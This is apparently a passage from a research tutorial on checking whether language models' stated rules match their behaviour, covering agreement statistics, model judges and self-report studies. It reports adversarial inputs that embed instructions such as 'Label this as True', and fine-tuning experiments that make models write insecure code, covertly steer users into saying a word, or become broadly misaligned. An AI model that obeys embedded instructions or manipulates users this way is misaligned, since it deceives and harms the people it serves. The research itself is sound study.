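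Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, using text and no Python. The overall percentages hardly changed, but only 54% to 56% of the puzzles received the same rule label in all three runs. Labels from any two runs matched 66% to 71% of the time. Two coders reading the same rule disagree about 15% of the time, so inconsistent coding could explain perhaps half of the label changes between runs. The rest probably occurred because the model gave a different rule. A label from a single run is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually handles a puzzle.

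### Cohen's kappa by hand

Two coders who say "no" to nearly every answer will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each coder's overall rate of "yes" and "no". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

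Suppose that two coders apply the naming code to 60 answers, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Total | 16 | 44 | 60 |

They agree on 14 + 40 = 54 answers, so p_o = 54/60 = 0.90.

Coder A says "yes" to 18 of the 60 answers (0.30) and coder B to 16 (0.267). By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.30 × 0.267 = 0.08 of the answers and "no" to 0.70 × 0.733 = 0.513. The agreement expected by chance is therefore p_e = 0.08 + 0.513 = 0.593.

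κ = (0.90 − 0.593) / (1 − 0.593) = 0.307 / 0.407 = 0.75

The coders therefore achieved about three quarters of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 answers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.57 to 0.94. Beger and colleagues' coders agreed on 84.8% of the rules, with a kappa of 0.70, which by the same formula implies that they would have agreed on roughly 49% by chance.

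Kappa can mislead when one label is rare, as "yes" was in gpt-4o's naming scores. If two coders each say "yes" to only one of 30 answers, and not the same one, they agree on 93.3% of the answers. Chance alone would produce 93.6% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. *AdversaBench* (2026), a benchmark that tries to provoke errors in language models, notes that Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990.

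One response is to use measures that depend less on how common each label is. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For a yes-or-no code, PABAK assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, which gives (0.933 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.87 in this example. This value is high even though the coders never agreed on a single "yes", the only label that matters for whether the model could name the ending. Publishing the four counts in the table is safer, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

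For graded scores, the agreement measure should also account for the size of each disagreement, because confusing 0 with 2 is worse than confusing 1 with 2. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. Correlation cannot replace kappa, because it can be perfect even when coders never agree. This happens if people score a set of answers 1 or 2 and another coder scores every answer one point lower. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses kappa as well as correlation to detect coders who are consistently too harsh or too lenient.

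### When a model can be the judge

A *model judge* is a language model that reads each answer and the coding instructions, then returns a score. It would save little time on the 60 runs in Ma and Xu's plural experiment, because two people could code those answers in an afternoon. It becomes useful when there are thousands of answers, because people can then code only a sample.

Some codes suit an LLM judge better than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests that judges may be better at detecting clear surface signals than at assessing nuance. Checking whether an answer calls -ka regular is close to detecting a surface signal, and a simple text search can find every answer that mentions the ending. Deciding whether a rule that fits the examples is also the intended one takes much finer judgement. Beger and colleagues coded their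 rules by hand and knew of no automatic way to sort them usefully.

Before using a judge, researchers need to know how well people agree with one another on the same code. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which scores the laws that models propose, five experts labelled 135 of the models' submissions. On the structure of the law, the judge agreed with the experts' combined label about as well as pairs of experts agreed with each other. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.84, and the pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

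High agreement with a combined label can also hide a poorly defined code. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, the judge reached a kappa of 0.71 with the majority vote of four experts on one dimension, although the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.40. According to the paper, this happened because voting cancels out differences in how strict each expert was. This is plausible, but a kappa of 0.40 also suggests that the instructions leave too much to personal judgement. In a probe, it would be better to rewrite such a code before giving it to a model.

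A judge can also be tested on answers with a known score, but obvious cases evidently make it look better than it will be in practice. *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark about new Korean words, gave its candidate judges 156 approved definitions and 410 deliberately wrong ones, and they classified 96% to 97% correctly. On 150 real judgements with three possible scores, the chosen judge agreed with a human expert only 81.3% of the time (kappa 0.72).

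For the plural task, the known answers should therefore include near misses: the correct rule in unusual words, the rule about common nouns, and a confident answer that names -po. A model may code these less reliably than ordinary answers. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when checking medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but much less when the concepts had been altered (0.24).

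A judge that does well on known answers can still distort the results when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts 90% of the answers that name -ka and 5% of those that don't. If half of the known answers name -ka, about 95% of its "yes" labels will be right. But if only 100 of 1,000 real answers name it, the judge will accept 90 of these and 45 of the other 900. A third of its "yes" labels will then be wrong, and the measured rate will be 13.5% instead of 10%.

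If the two error rates are the same on the real answers, researchers can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-yes rate) / (recognition rate − false-yes rate) = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

This recovers the overall rate but does not show which labels are wrong, so people should still check a random sample of the judge's "yes" and "no" labels from the actual experiment.

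Researchers should calculate agreement separately for each code and each type of answer. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), kappa between a judge and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across three judges and seven criteria. High average agreement on a probe could likewise come from an easy code, such as whether the answer names the rule, and hide poor agreement on whether a rule was intended.

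Running a judge again measures its consistency but not its accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges that chose between pairs of answers. The small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the first and second positions, so it was repeating the same bias. A probe usually has the judge score one answer at a time, which removes this problem. One could check for a similar bias by listing the possible scores in a different order and seeing whether the results change.

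A judge may favour answers like its own, so it is also sensible to use one from a different developer than the model under test. *KoAGE* used Claude Opus 5 as its judge but switched to GPT-5.6 Luna for answers from Claude models. The judge's instructions need proofreading too. Zheng and colleagues published instructions that list three dimensions to score, define only one, and require reasons for four. Their judge still agreed closely with human raters, but anyone reusing the instructions should correct these inconsistencies first.

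### Blind coding and unclear answers

Coders who know which model wrote an answer, or how well it did on the task, may read a vague sentence more generously. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the experts did not know which model they were assessing, how it had scored, or what label the judge had given. A probe needs the same precautions. Ma and Xu compared the codes for each run with how often it used -ka. If a coder had known which runs used -ka heavily and read their answers more generously, this alone could have produced a correlation.

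To keep the coding blind, someone other than the coders can remove the model names, shuffle the answers from all models and conditions, and store the test results in a separate file. The condition is harder to hide, because judging whether a rule fits the examples requires knowing which examples the model saw. Coders can instead record only the claim in each answer, such as "-ka is regular", and a second person or a short program can then compare it with the examples for that run.

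The coding instructions should settle the most common doubtful cases before anyone reads the real answers. These rules would work for the plural task:

| Doubtful answer | How to code it |
|---|---|
| Reports no pattern at first, then names -ka in reply to the follow-up | Code the two replies separately, because the follow-up implies that there was a pattern |
| "Possibly -ka" | Count it as naming -ka, and mark it as uncertain |
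| Names -ka, then withdraws it | Code the final position, and note the change |
| Gives "mawgka" as an example but states no rule | Record that the form appears, but don't count it as naming the rule |
| Is blank, breaks off, or discusses something else | Mark it as non-responsive |
| Has two reasonable readings | Mark it as unclear, and let a second coder decide without seeing the first decision |

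If a new kind of doubtful answer turns up during coding, the coders should add a rule for it and apply that rule to every answer, including those they have already coded.

Beger and colleagues coded unclear and non-responsive answers separately from incorrect ones. A model that gives no usable answer may or may not have learned the rule, and counting that answer as incorrect would assume that it has not. Leaving such answers out assumes that they resemble the rest. Researchers can avoid both assumptions by reporting a range. If 20 of 60 answers name -ka, 30 do not and 10 are unclear, then between 33% and 50% name it. If the conclusion holds at both ends of this range, the unclear answers do not affect it.

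## Checking the stated rule against the behaviour

The codes for a model's answer mean little until someone compares them with what the model did during the task. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | In the plural task | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and stated | Writes "sepka" and says that -ka is the regular ending | The model worked out the rule only when asked |
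| Applied only | Writes "sepka" but names no ending | It copied a similar plural, or the question missed what it knew |
| Stated only | Says that -ka is the regular ending but writes "sep" | It cannot carry out the rule, or it found the rule too late |
| Neither | Writes "sep" and names no ending | It followed a different rule, which it may have described correctly |

An experimenter needs a cutoff for "applied" to sort runs into these rows. In Ma and Xu's condition with four exceptions, a model that copied the ending of a random noun each time would use -ka in 56% of its answers. It would use -ka in at least 10 of 12 answers in only 4.6% of runs, so 10 is a reasonable minimum. The experimenter should fix the cutoff before seeing the results, because changing it would move some runs to a different row.

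### Matching the intended rule and predicting the answers

A stated rule can be right because it matches the rule the experimenter built into the examples or because it predicts the answers the model gave. The naming code measures only whether the stated rule matches the experimenter's. *Rule-behaviour agreement* is the share of the model's own answers that its stated rule correctly predicts.

The two measures can disagree when a model has learned a rule of its own. Suppose that a model forms the plurals of ten new nouns and then says, "Nouns ending in -in take -po, and all others take -ka." The intended rule is that new nouns always take -ka. With these invented results, the "wrong" rule is the better description of what the model did:

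| New nouns | Model's ending | Intended rule predicts | Stated rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| sep, norg, geed, fluggit | -ka | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| daffin, bleggin, tovin, sarpin | -po | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| morlin | -ka | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| plim | none | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The intended rule's score of 5 out of 10 is the model's accuracy on the task, so this comparison requires no extra data. This model would get a "no" under Ma and Xu's naming code, and its accuracy is mediocre, but it described its own behaviour fairly well.

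One can also calculate Cohen's kappa by treating the rule and the model as two coders. The stated rule predicts -ka five times and -po five times, and the model used -ka five times and -po four times. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.45) / 0.55 = 0.64. The intended rule always predicts -ka, so its chance agreement is 0.50 and its kappa is zero. It also helps to report the items on which the rules disagree. In this case they disagree on the five nouns in -in, where the stated rule matches the model's answer four times and the intended rule matches it once.

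A match between the stated rule and the model's earlier answers is weak evidence that the model applied that rule, because the model can read those answers and summarise them. In the extreme case, it could list all ten plurals and score 100%. A better test is to copy the conversation after the tenth noun, ask for the rule in the copy, and check whether that rule predicts the model's later answers in the original.

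A program, or a person who has not seen the model's answers, should apply the stated rule to the items. Some rules make no prediction for some items. For example, "Some nouns take -ka" does not predict whether "sep" takes it. The experimenter should report how many answers the rule covers and how many of those it predicts correctly. Otherwise, a model could score well by stating a rule that covers only the easy items.

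### GPT-4's rules for coloured shapes

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, measured the agreement between GPT-4's stated rules and its behaviour, which they called "consistency". They adapted an experiment in which people learned an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", by seeing which objects it described. The objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. Of the 112 rules used to define the adjective, 34 concerned only the object itself, such as "blue or small". The other 78 concerned its relation to the objects shown with it, such as "same color as another object".

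GPT-4 read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" in place of the pictures and labelled each object True or False. For each rule, it worked through 25 sets of objects, about 75 objects in all. Before each new set, it saw the correct labels for all earlier sets and had to write down the rule it had inferred, then label the new objects.

The researchers converted GPT-4's statements into short programs, with GPT-3.5 writing the first drafts, and ran them to see which labels they produced. They checked the programs by hand for all 34 simple rules and for a random sample of 16 relational ones.

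| | Simple rules | Relational rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's correct labels, last quarter of objects | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| People's correct labels, last quarter of objects | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4's labels that its stated rule predicted | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample) |
| Earlier examples that its stated rule fitted | 90.1% | 76.6% (sample) |
| Final stated rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 0% |

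On the relational rules, GPT-4 never ended with the right rule, but the wrong rules it stated predicted more than 95% of its labels. The true rules predicted only about 69% of its labels, although the 69% figure covers all 78 rules and only the last quarter of the objects. Coding only whether the stated rule was correct would have put all of these cases under "applied only" or "neither".

Many of the wrong rules were long lists of features. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", GPT-4's final rule covered large objects, medium triangles, and small rectangles or triangles, and it fitted only 35% of the examples. When the true rule was "blue or green", its rule covered green objects plus blue triangles and rectangles. This left out only the blue circles and fitted 95% of the examples.

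For the simple rules, ambiguous examples can't explain the mistakes. There are only 27 combinations of size, colour and shape, and 75 random objects would include about 25 of them. Almost any wrong rule would therefore conflict with an example GPT-4 had seen.

Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's stated rules and its labels most likely come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote each rule before the labels, in the same reply, so the rule was in its context during labelling. If it simply followed the written rule, agreement would be high even if its labels would have been different without that rule.

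Asking for the rule seems to have changed how GPT-4 labelled the objects. For the simple rules, it got 98.7% right in the last quarter when it only had to label them (about 8 errors in 630 objects), compared with 93.4% when it also had to state a rule (about 42 errors). For the relational rules, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. Testing whether the stated rules describe GPT-4's ordinary labelling would require comparing them with labels from a copy of the conversation in which nobody asked for a rule.

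The study also ran a Bayesian program that tracks the probability of many possible rules. Its most probable rule predicted about 90% of its labels, less than GPT-4's stated rules did. Loo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to random noise that the program includes to imitate people. A learner can follow a rule and still make slips, so agreement below 100% doesn't show that a report is false.

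No comparable figure exists for people. The researchers in the original experiment asked participants for their rules but did not analyse the descriptions, which they found much less specific than the rules participants seemed to be applying.

### Testing the rule with altered inputs

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, checked more carefully which rule a model was following. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 types of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "starts with the word 'lizard'". Each input is a string of five words or digits, and the model labels it True or False after seeing labelled examples.

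Ordinary examples fit many different rules. A model that has learned "contains the word 'dog'" may or may not accept "DOG", "d og" or "canine". The dataset therefore includes 15 kinds of adversarial input, which change the capitals, spacing, spelling or language of a word, or add an instruction such as "Label this as True". If a model still gives the expected labels on kinds of alteration absent from its examples, it is probably following something close to the intended rule.

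The researchers asked each model to identify the three rules it had classified best, first by choosing between two options and then in its own words. They did most of this work by June 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs classified correctly | 99% | 100% |
| Altered inputs classified correctly | 90% | 93% |
| Right rule chosen from two | 45% | 100% |
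| Right rule stated in its own words | 7% | 72% |

GPT-3 shows the "applied only" outcome clearly. It classified nearly as well as GPT-4 but did no better than chance when choosing between two rules, and it stated the right rule in about 7 of 96 answers. The two models' best three rules may have differed, which could explain some of the 65-point gap between the models, but probably not all of it.

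Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify better. The fine-tuned model labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly on ten types of rule, but it stated no rule correctly in 200 attempts. The training had taught it the kind of task, but it still had to infer the particular word to look for from 32 labelled examples, which were in the prompt when it failed to state the rule.

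When choosing between two options, the model did better than chance on only six of the ten types. On "does not start with" a given word, it chose the right rule 8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something must have systematically led it to prefer the wrong option. Practice at choosing between explanations of other rules raised this to 73%, which suggests that the earlier score reflected how the model handled the question more than what it could work out.

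Practice at writing explanations of other rules helped much less. Seven of the ten rule types stayed at 0%, and the best reached 40%. The model often named the right word but not the condition. For the rule "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", it wrote that the input repeats "bat" and contains "bat".

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple classifier at the end of the network, which the model would be unable to describe, but they did not test this. Alternatively, training a model to answer only True or False may make it worse at writing explanations. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* reports a similar result in models that learned to solve a new grid-world game by trial and error but could not explain their moves.

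Sherburn and colleagues would have accepted any stated rule that described the model's behaviour, even if it was not the one they had used, but they read hundreds of answers and found no such case. At these accuracies, another rule could fit only slightly better than the intended one. If a model follows the intended rule on 93% of inputs, another rule can do better only by explaining some of the remaining 7%. On the relational rules, GPT-4's labels matched the true rule only about two thirds of the time, so another rule could have fit much better.

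No published work seems to have run ArticulateRules on a model from 2025 or 2026. A new run would probably need harder rules. Sherburn and colleagues chose rules that the models of the time could state only occasionally, because a task cannot measure differences between models if they all score 0% or all score 100%.

### A rule the model does not follow

The opposite gap appears when a model states or receives a rule but its answers don't follow it. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed rules from examples. A program chose the rule that best fitted the examples and sent it back to GPT-4 for revision if it got any of them wrong. The researchers then had both a program and GPT-4 apply the final rule to new cases and compared the results.

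The widest gap was on MiniSCAN, where the rule is a small grammar for translating invented words such as "dax" into sequences of colours. A program applying GPT-4's grammars solved more than 80% of the tasks, but GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied them itself.

Under this strict measure, a task counts as solved only if every new case in it is right. When GPT-4 answered MiniSCAN questions directly, without stating a rule, it got 61.7% of the individual cases right but solved no tasks. GPT-4 may therefore have applied most of its grammar correctly and still solved almost no tasks, because it made a mistake somewhere in nearly every one.

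Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, kept the rule the same and made the task longer. They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might be using "plus", or might be using "quus", which gives the same results for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The person's past sums can't show which rule it is. Similarly, high agreement between a model's stated rule and its behaviour shows only that the rule holds for the kind of items in the test.

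In one experiment, Barman and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. They gave it a scanning rule: assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and change to no on reaching a counterexample. The rule improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones, even though the prompt contained the same simple rule.

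They also gave models a procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time and had them write out every step. As the numbers went from 5 digits to 35, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 90% to 39%.

Qwen3-32B's written steps show that even its correct sums rarely came from the procedure. It got 594 of 1,000 sums right, but only 28 of those answers followed from its own last step. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero in every column, which would have led to 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460. A grader who saw only the final answers would have concluded that it could follow the rule.

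The procedure still helped Qwen3-32B. On 35-digit numbers, the model got 39% right with the procedure, 26% when it answered directly, and 14% when it worked step by step in its own way. It removed the digits from the two numbers correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, so it may have benefited from having the columns laid out in order without following the rest of the instructions.

This kind of failure is even harder to spot with yes-or-no questions. Barman and colleagues gave models 500 geometry problems, such as whether three points lie on a line, along with the formula for each, and checked the working behind every correct answer. OLMo 2 32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its answers were both correct and supported by sound working. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 80.0% and 69.0%.

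None of these are leading models of late 2026, and Qwen3 ran with its reasoning mode off, so accuracy will collapse at a different point for current models. The experiments still show that a "stated only" result has at least two explanations. The model may have identified the rule but be unable to carry it out, as probably happened when o3 stated the intended rule for more image puzzles than it solved. Or it may be able to carry out the rule but have done something else during the task.

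When a model's answers don't match the rule it states, it may have used a different rule or failed to apply the stated one correctly. To help separate these explanations, the experimenter can give the model its stated rule in a fresh conversation, without the examples, and ask it to apply the rule to the same test items. If it now follows the rule, the model was able to apply it but did not do so in the original task. If it still makes mistakes, its original answers are weak evidence of which rule it was trying to follow.

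### Rules in an agent's own notes

Some AI agents keep notes on what they have learned and use them in later tasks. These notes are also stated rules, so researchers can check them against what the agent does next. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a curriculum of 80 hidden rules, in which each new level added a rule to the earlier ones.

In a typical task, the agent writes a program that counts all flight segments except those "in review queue B8". The label secretly stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, an airline group. The agent knows from the start that Lufthansa belongs. From feedback on its practice attempts, it learns that Thai Airways does too and that ITA Airways does not. The test includes airlines that never came up in those attempts, such as United.

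The agents could pass practice by listing the airlines they had seen, and many did only that. Two of the six methods tested, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, revise a set of notes after every attempt. With GPT-6-Luna, 91% of these notes either listed only the values from practice or contained nothing about the label. Only 6% named the hidden group, listed its members, or named a slightly broader group, compared with 58% for the stronger GPT-6-Sol.

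The notes predicted the agent's behaviour well. When the notes identified the group, the agent's program correctly left out 89% of the members the agent had never seen and kept 93% of the non-members. When the notes listed only the values from practice, the program left out 9% of the unseen members. An agent with such a list had failed to learn the intended rule, but it had written down the cruder rule that its program followed.

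As with GPT-4's rules for shapes, the agent wrote its program after writing the notes and could see them as it did so. The agreement therefore shows that the agent used its notes, but not that the notes described a rule it was already following. GPT-6-Luna also labelled the notes, including its own, though without seeing the test results.

Agents in this curriculum rarely stated a rule and then ignored it. The closest case is a condition in which the researchers told models the names of the hidden groups. GPT-6-Luna then solved only 40% of the tests that depended on unseen members, and it wrongly left out 42% of the non-members. Four other models did about as badly.

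Missing facts may explain some of this. The benchmark accepts a group if GPT-6-Luna classifies at least 80% of the relevant values correctly on average, but the program must treat all nine new values in each test correctly. A model that knows what "founding members of Star Alliance" means may still be wrong about which airlines they were. When ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet received the names with the practice feedback, they solved 52% to 57%.

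### How correlations can mislead

Correlations between reports and behaviour, like those Ma and Xu calculated, need variation in both measures. With a *floor effect*, such as gpt-4o's zeros for naming -ka, we can't tell whether knowledge and behaviour are related. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top of the scale.

Even without a complete floor or ceiling, very uneven totals limit how high a correlation can go. For two yes-or-no measures, the formula is

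r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here *a* is the number of runs that name the ending and use it, *b* the number that only name it, *c* the number that only use it, and *d* the number that do neither. Suppose 14 of 15 runs use -ka on most nouns, and 10 of those 14 name it. Every run that names the ending also uses it, so the reports fit the behaviour about as well as they could. Yet with *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the correlation is only 10/√700, or 0.38.

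When both measures are near ceiling, a single run can also determine the correlation. If the model names -ka in 14 of 15 runs and uses it in 14 of 15, the correlation is 1 if the same run is the exception on both measures, but −0.07 if the exceptions are different runs.

A ceiling effect may not fully explain why Ma and Xu found no significant correlation in o3-mini's runs with four exceptions. The model used -ka in 75.6% of its answers, and its runs varied widely. Ten runs named the ending, so if 11 runs had always used it and 4 had never used it, the correlation between using and naming it could have been as high as 0.85. A strong correlation was therefore possible, and its absence may also mean that the reports and the behaviour were only loosely related.

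Pooling different models or conditions can create a correlation that exists in none of them. In this invented example, each model has 25 runs:

| | Named and used | Named only | Used only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Weaker model | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Both together | 17 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 0.36 |

Within each model, runs that named the ending were no more or less likely to use it than runs that didn't. The 50 runs together show a correlation of 0.36 (p ≈ 0.01) only because one model is better at both naming and using the ending. The correlation of 0.54 that Zheng and colleagues found across 48 combinations of models and tasks may be partly due to the same effect.

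Pooled totals can also hide a relationship between the stated rule and the behaviour. Suppose a model uses -ka throughout five runs and -po throughout another five. Agreement between rule and behaviour is 100% if the model names the ending it used in every run, and zero if it names the other ending every time. In both cases, the model uses -ka in half of the runs and names it in half, so the totals are the same. The experimenter therefore has to compare the stated rule with the answers within each run before averaging the results.

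Mixing easy and hard test items causes a similar problem. In the hidden-rule curriculum, each level has five tests, and the number that depend on unseen members rises from one at level 1 to four at level 4. An agent that has learned nothing beyond the original example passes all the others, so it scores 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on the four levels, or 50% on average. ACE with GPT-6-Luna scored about 53% overall but solved only 8% of the tests that required the hidden rule. Correlating the overall score with the quality of its notes would mostly have measured how many easy tests each level contained.

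## Probing rules learned in training, with no examples in the prompt

An experimenter can ask a fine-tuned model to state its rule in a new conversation that contains no examples. Unless the model guesses, a correct answer has to draw on information stored in its weights during training.

The training examples must show the rule without describing it, since a model trained on the sentence "the regular ending is -ka" could repeat it. The rule must also be hard to guess from general knowledge. Even in a fresh conversation without the original examples, a reasoning model can write out a few plurals of its own, identify the shared ending -ka, and report that. The report would be accurate, but the model would have inferred the rule from its own output, as an outside observer could.

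### A city identified by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and cities identified only by code names. One example gives the distance from Santiago to "City 50337" as 11,800 kilometres. City 50337 is Paris, but no training example uses that name. A single distance only narrows the location to a circle around Santiago, so the model has to combine many examples to identify the city.

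Each model learned about five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and wrote questions about distance and direction in five wordings, which made 5,000 examples. Comparisons among the hidden cities added 45 per city, for a total of 25,225. The researchers also shifted every distance at random by up to 200 kilometres so that a model could not match it to a memorised figure.

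In a new conversation, the researchers then asked, "What city encodes to City 50337?" Across ten models, each trained with different code numbers, 56% of the answers were right, not counting refusals.

A model might answer "Paris" because Paris is famous. To allow for this, the researchers set a baseline by measuring how often the models gave each city's name when asked about any of the five codes. A model that always named one of the five cities, without knowing which code was which, would score 20%. The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned. It had to answer without written reasoning, and it did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models therefore probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling a few examples when asked and working it out from those.

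The researchers made the task easier, though. They told the model in the instructions that the codes stood for real cities, and they picked famous cities because models that had learned about Ankara tended to answer "Istanbul".

### Functions and coins

Another task in the same study comes closer to stating a rule. GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name, from examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers then asked it to write each function's definition in Python. It wrote a correct definition about 65% of the time for the function that subtracts 1, but showed no sign of being able to define the one that adds 5.

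The wrong answers for "add 5" were often "add 1", "add 2" or "add 3", so the models had evidently learned that the function adds a small number. Other wrong answers were just the text that Python displays for a function object. The model had instructions to act as a Python interpreter and seems to have treated the question as code to run. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would count both kinds of wrong answer as ignorance of the rule.

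In a harder version, the functions had no names, and each model learned from a mixture of two functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3". The models reproduced the training outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the right pair of functions from a list, they beat the baseline but still did poorly. A name may help a model store what it learns, and it gives the experimenter something to ask about, but a rule for forming plurals normally has no name.

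In a third task, the models learned to predict flips of biased coins. When Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model preferred 80%, including those trained on 70%. But the models had learned a stronger bias than the one in their data. Those trained on 70% gave the likelier side a probability of about 82%, and those trained on 80% gave it about 97%. The first group's answer of 80% was therefore close to the probability they used in their own predictions, although it was wrong about their training data.

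The models trained on the 80% coin gave that answer a higher probability. The researchers could tell from this difference alone which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had learned. Answer probabilities, where a provider reveals them, can therefore show knowledge that the answers themselves do not.

### Models that describe their own tendencies

In one task from *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between lotteries, training some to take risks and others to avoid them. They then asked each model, with no examples in the prompt, to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a model trained to take risks as answering "Risk-seeking". The two kinds of training serve as controls for each other, because a model that relied on general beliefs about AI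 systems would describe itself the same way after either.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. For the lottery task, they trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. They then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and asked it to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All of the model's answers described it as risk-seeking.

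The researchers also trained a coding model to write insecure software and asked it whether its code was secure. In the third task, a model learned to avoid a particular word, such as "ring", while steering the conversation so that the user would say it. The researchers then asked the model to name the word.

The main aim was to find out how small a change to a model could produce such reports. The researchers used *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that they trained while leaving the original weights alone. The smallest possible adapter has *rank 1*. If a layer of the model turns an input *x* into *Wx*, a rank-1 adapter changes the result to

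output = *Wx* + α*b*(*a* · *x*)

Here *a* and *b* are trained lists of numbers, and α is a fixed constant. Because *a* · *x* is a single number, the adapter can only add a multiple of *b*. In a further test, the researchers removed the adapter and instead added a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal state. The table shows how often the answers described the trained behaviour correctly.

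| Trained behaviour | Large adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The rank-1 figures are for the best layer in each task, so they are somewhat inflated. Models are unlikely to be giving the right answers about risk and code by default, even though those questions offer few possible answers. When the researchers added directions learned from risky choices to a model being asked about its code, at most 22% of the answers called the code insecure. In the reverse test, at most 11% described the model as risk-seeking.

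The success of a single direction suggests that the model already has a concept of risk from its original training, and that fine-tuning may strengthen this concept in everything the model does, including choosing lotteries and describing itself. The report would then be accurate because it shares a cause with the behaviour, and the model would not need to examine its choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the lottery result to require *privileged access*, which the next section defines and tests, but a shared cause could also produce it. A shared cause would probably not help the model much in stating an arbitrary rule such as "add -ka", for which it has no existing concept.

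Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such reports change when the behaviour changes back. They trained GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, both of which can make a model behave harmfully in general. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. On scales from 0 to 1, with averages across the three sizes, the results were:

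| | Harmful behaviour | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

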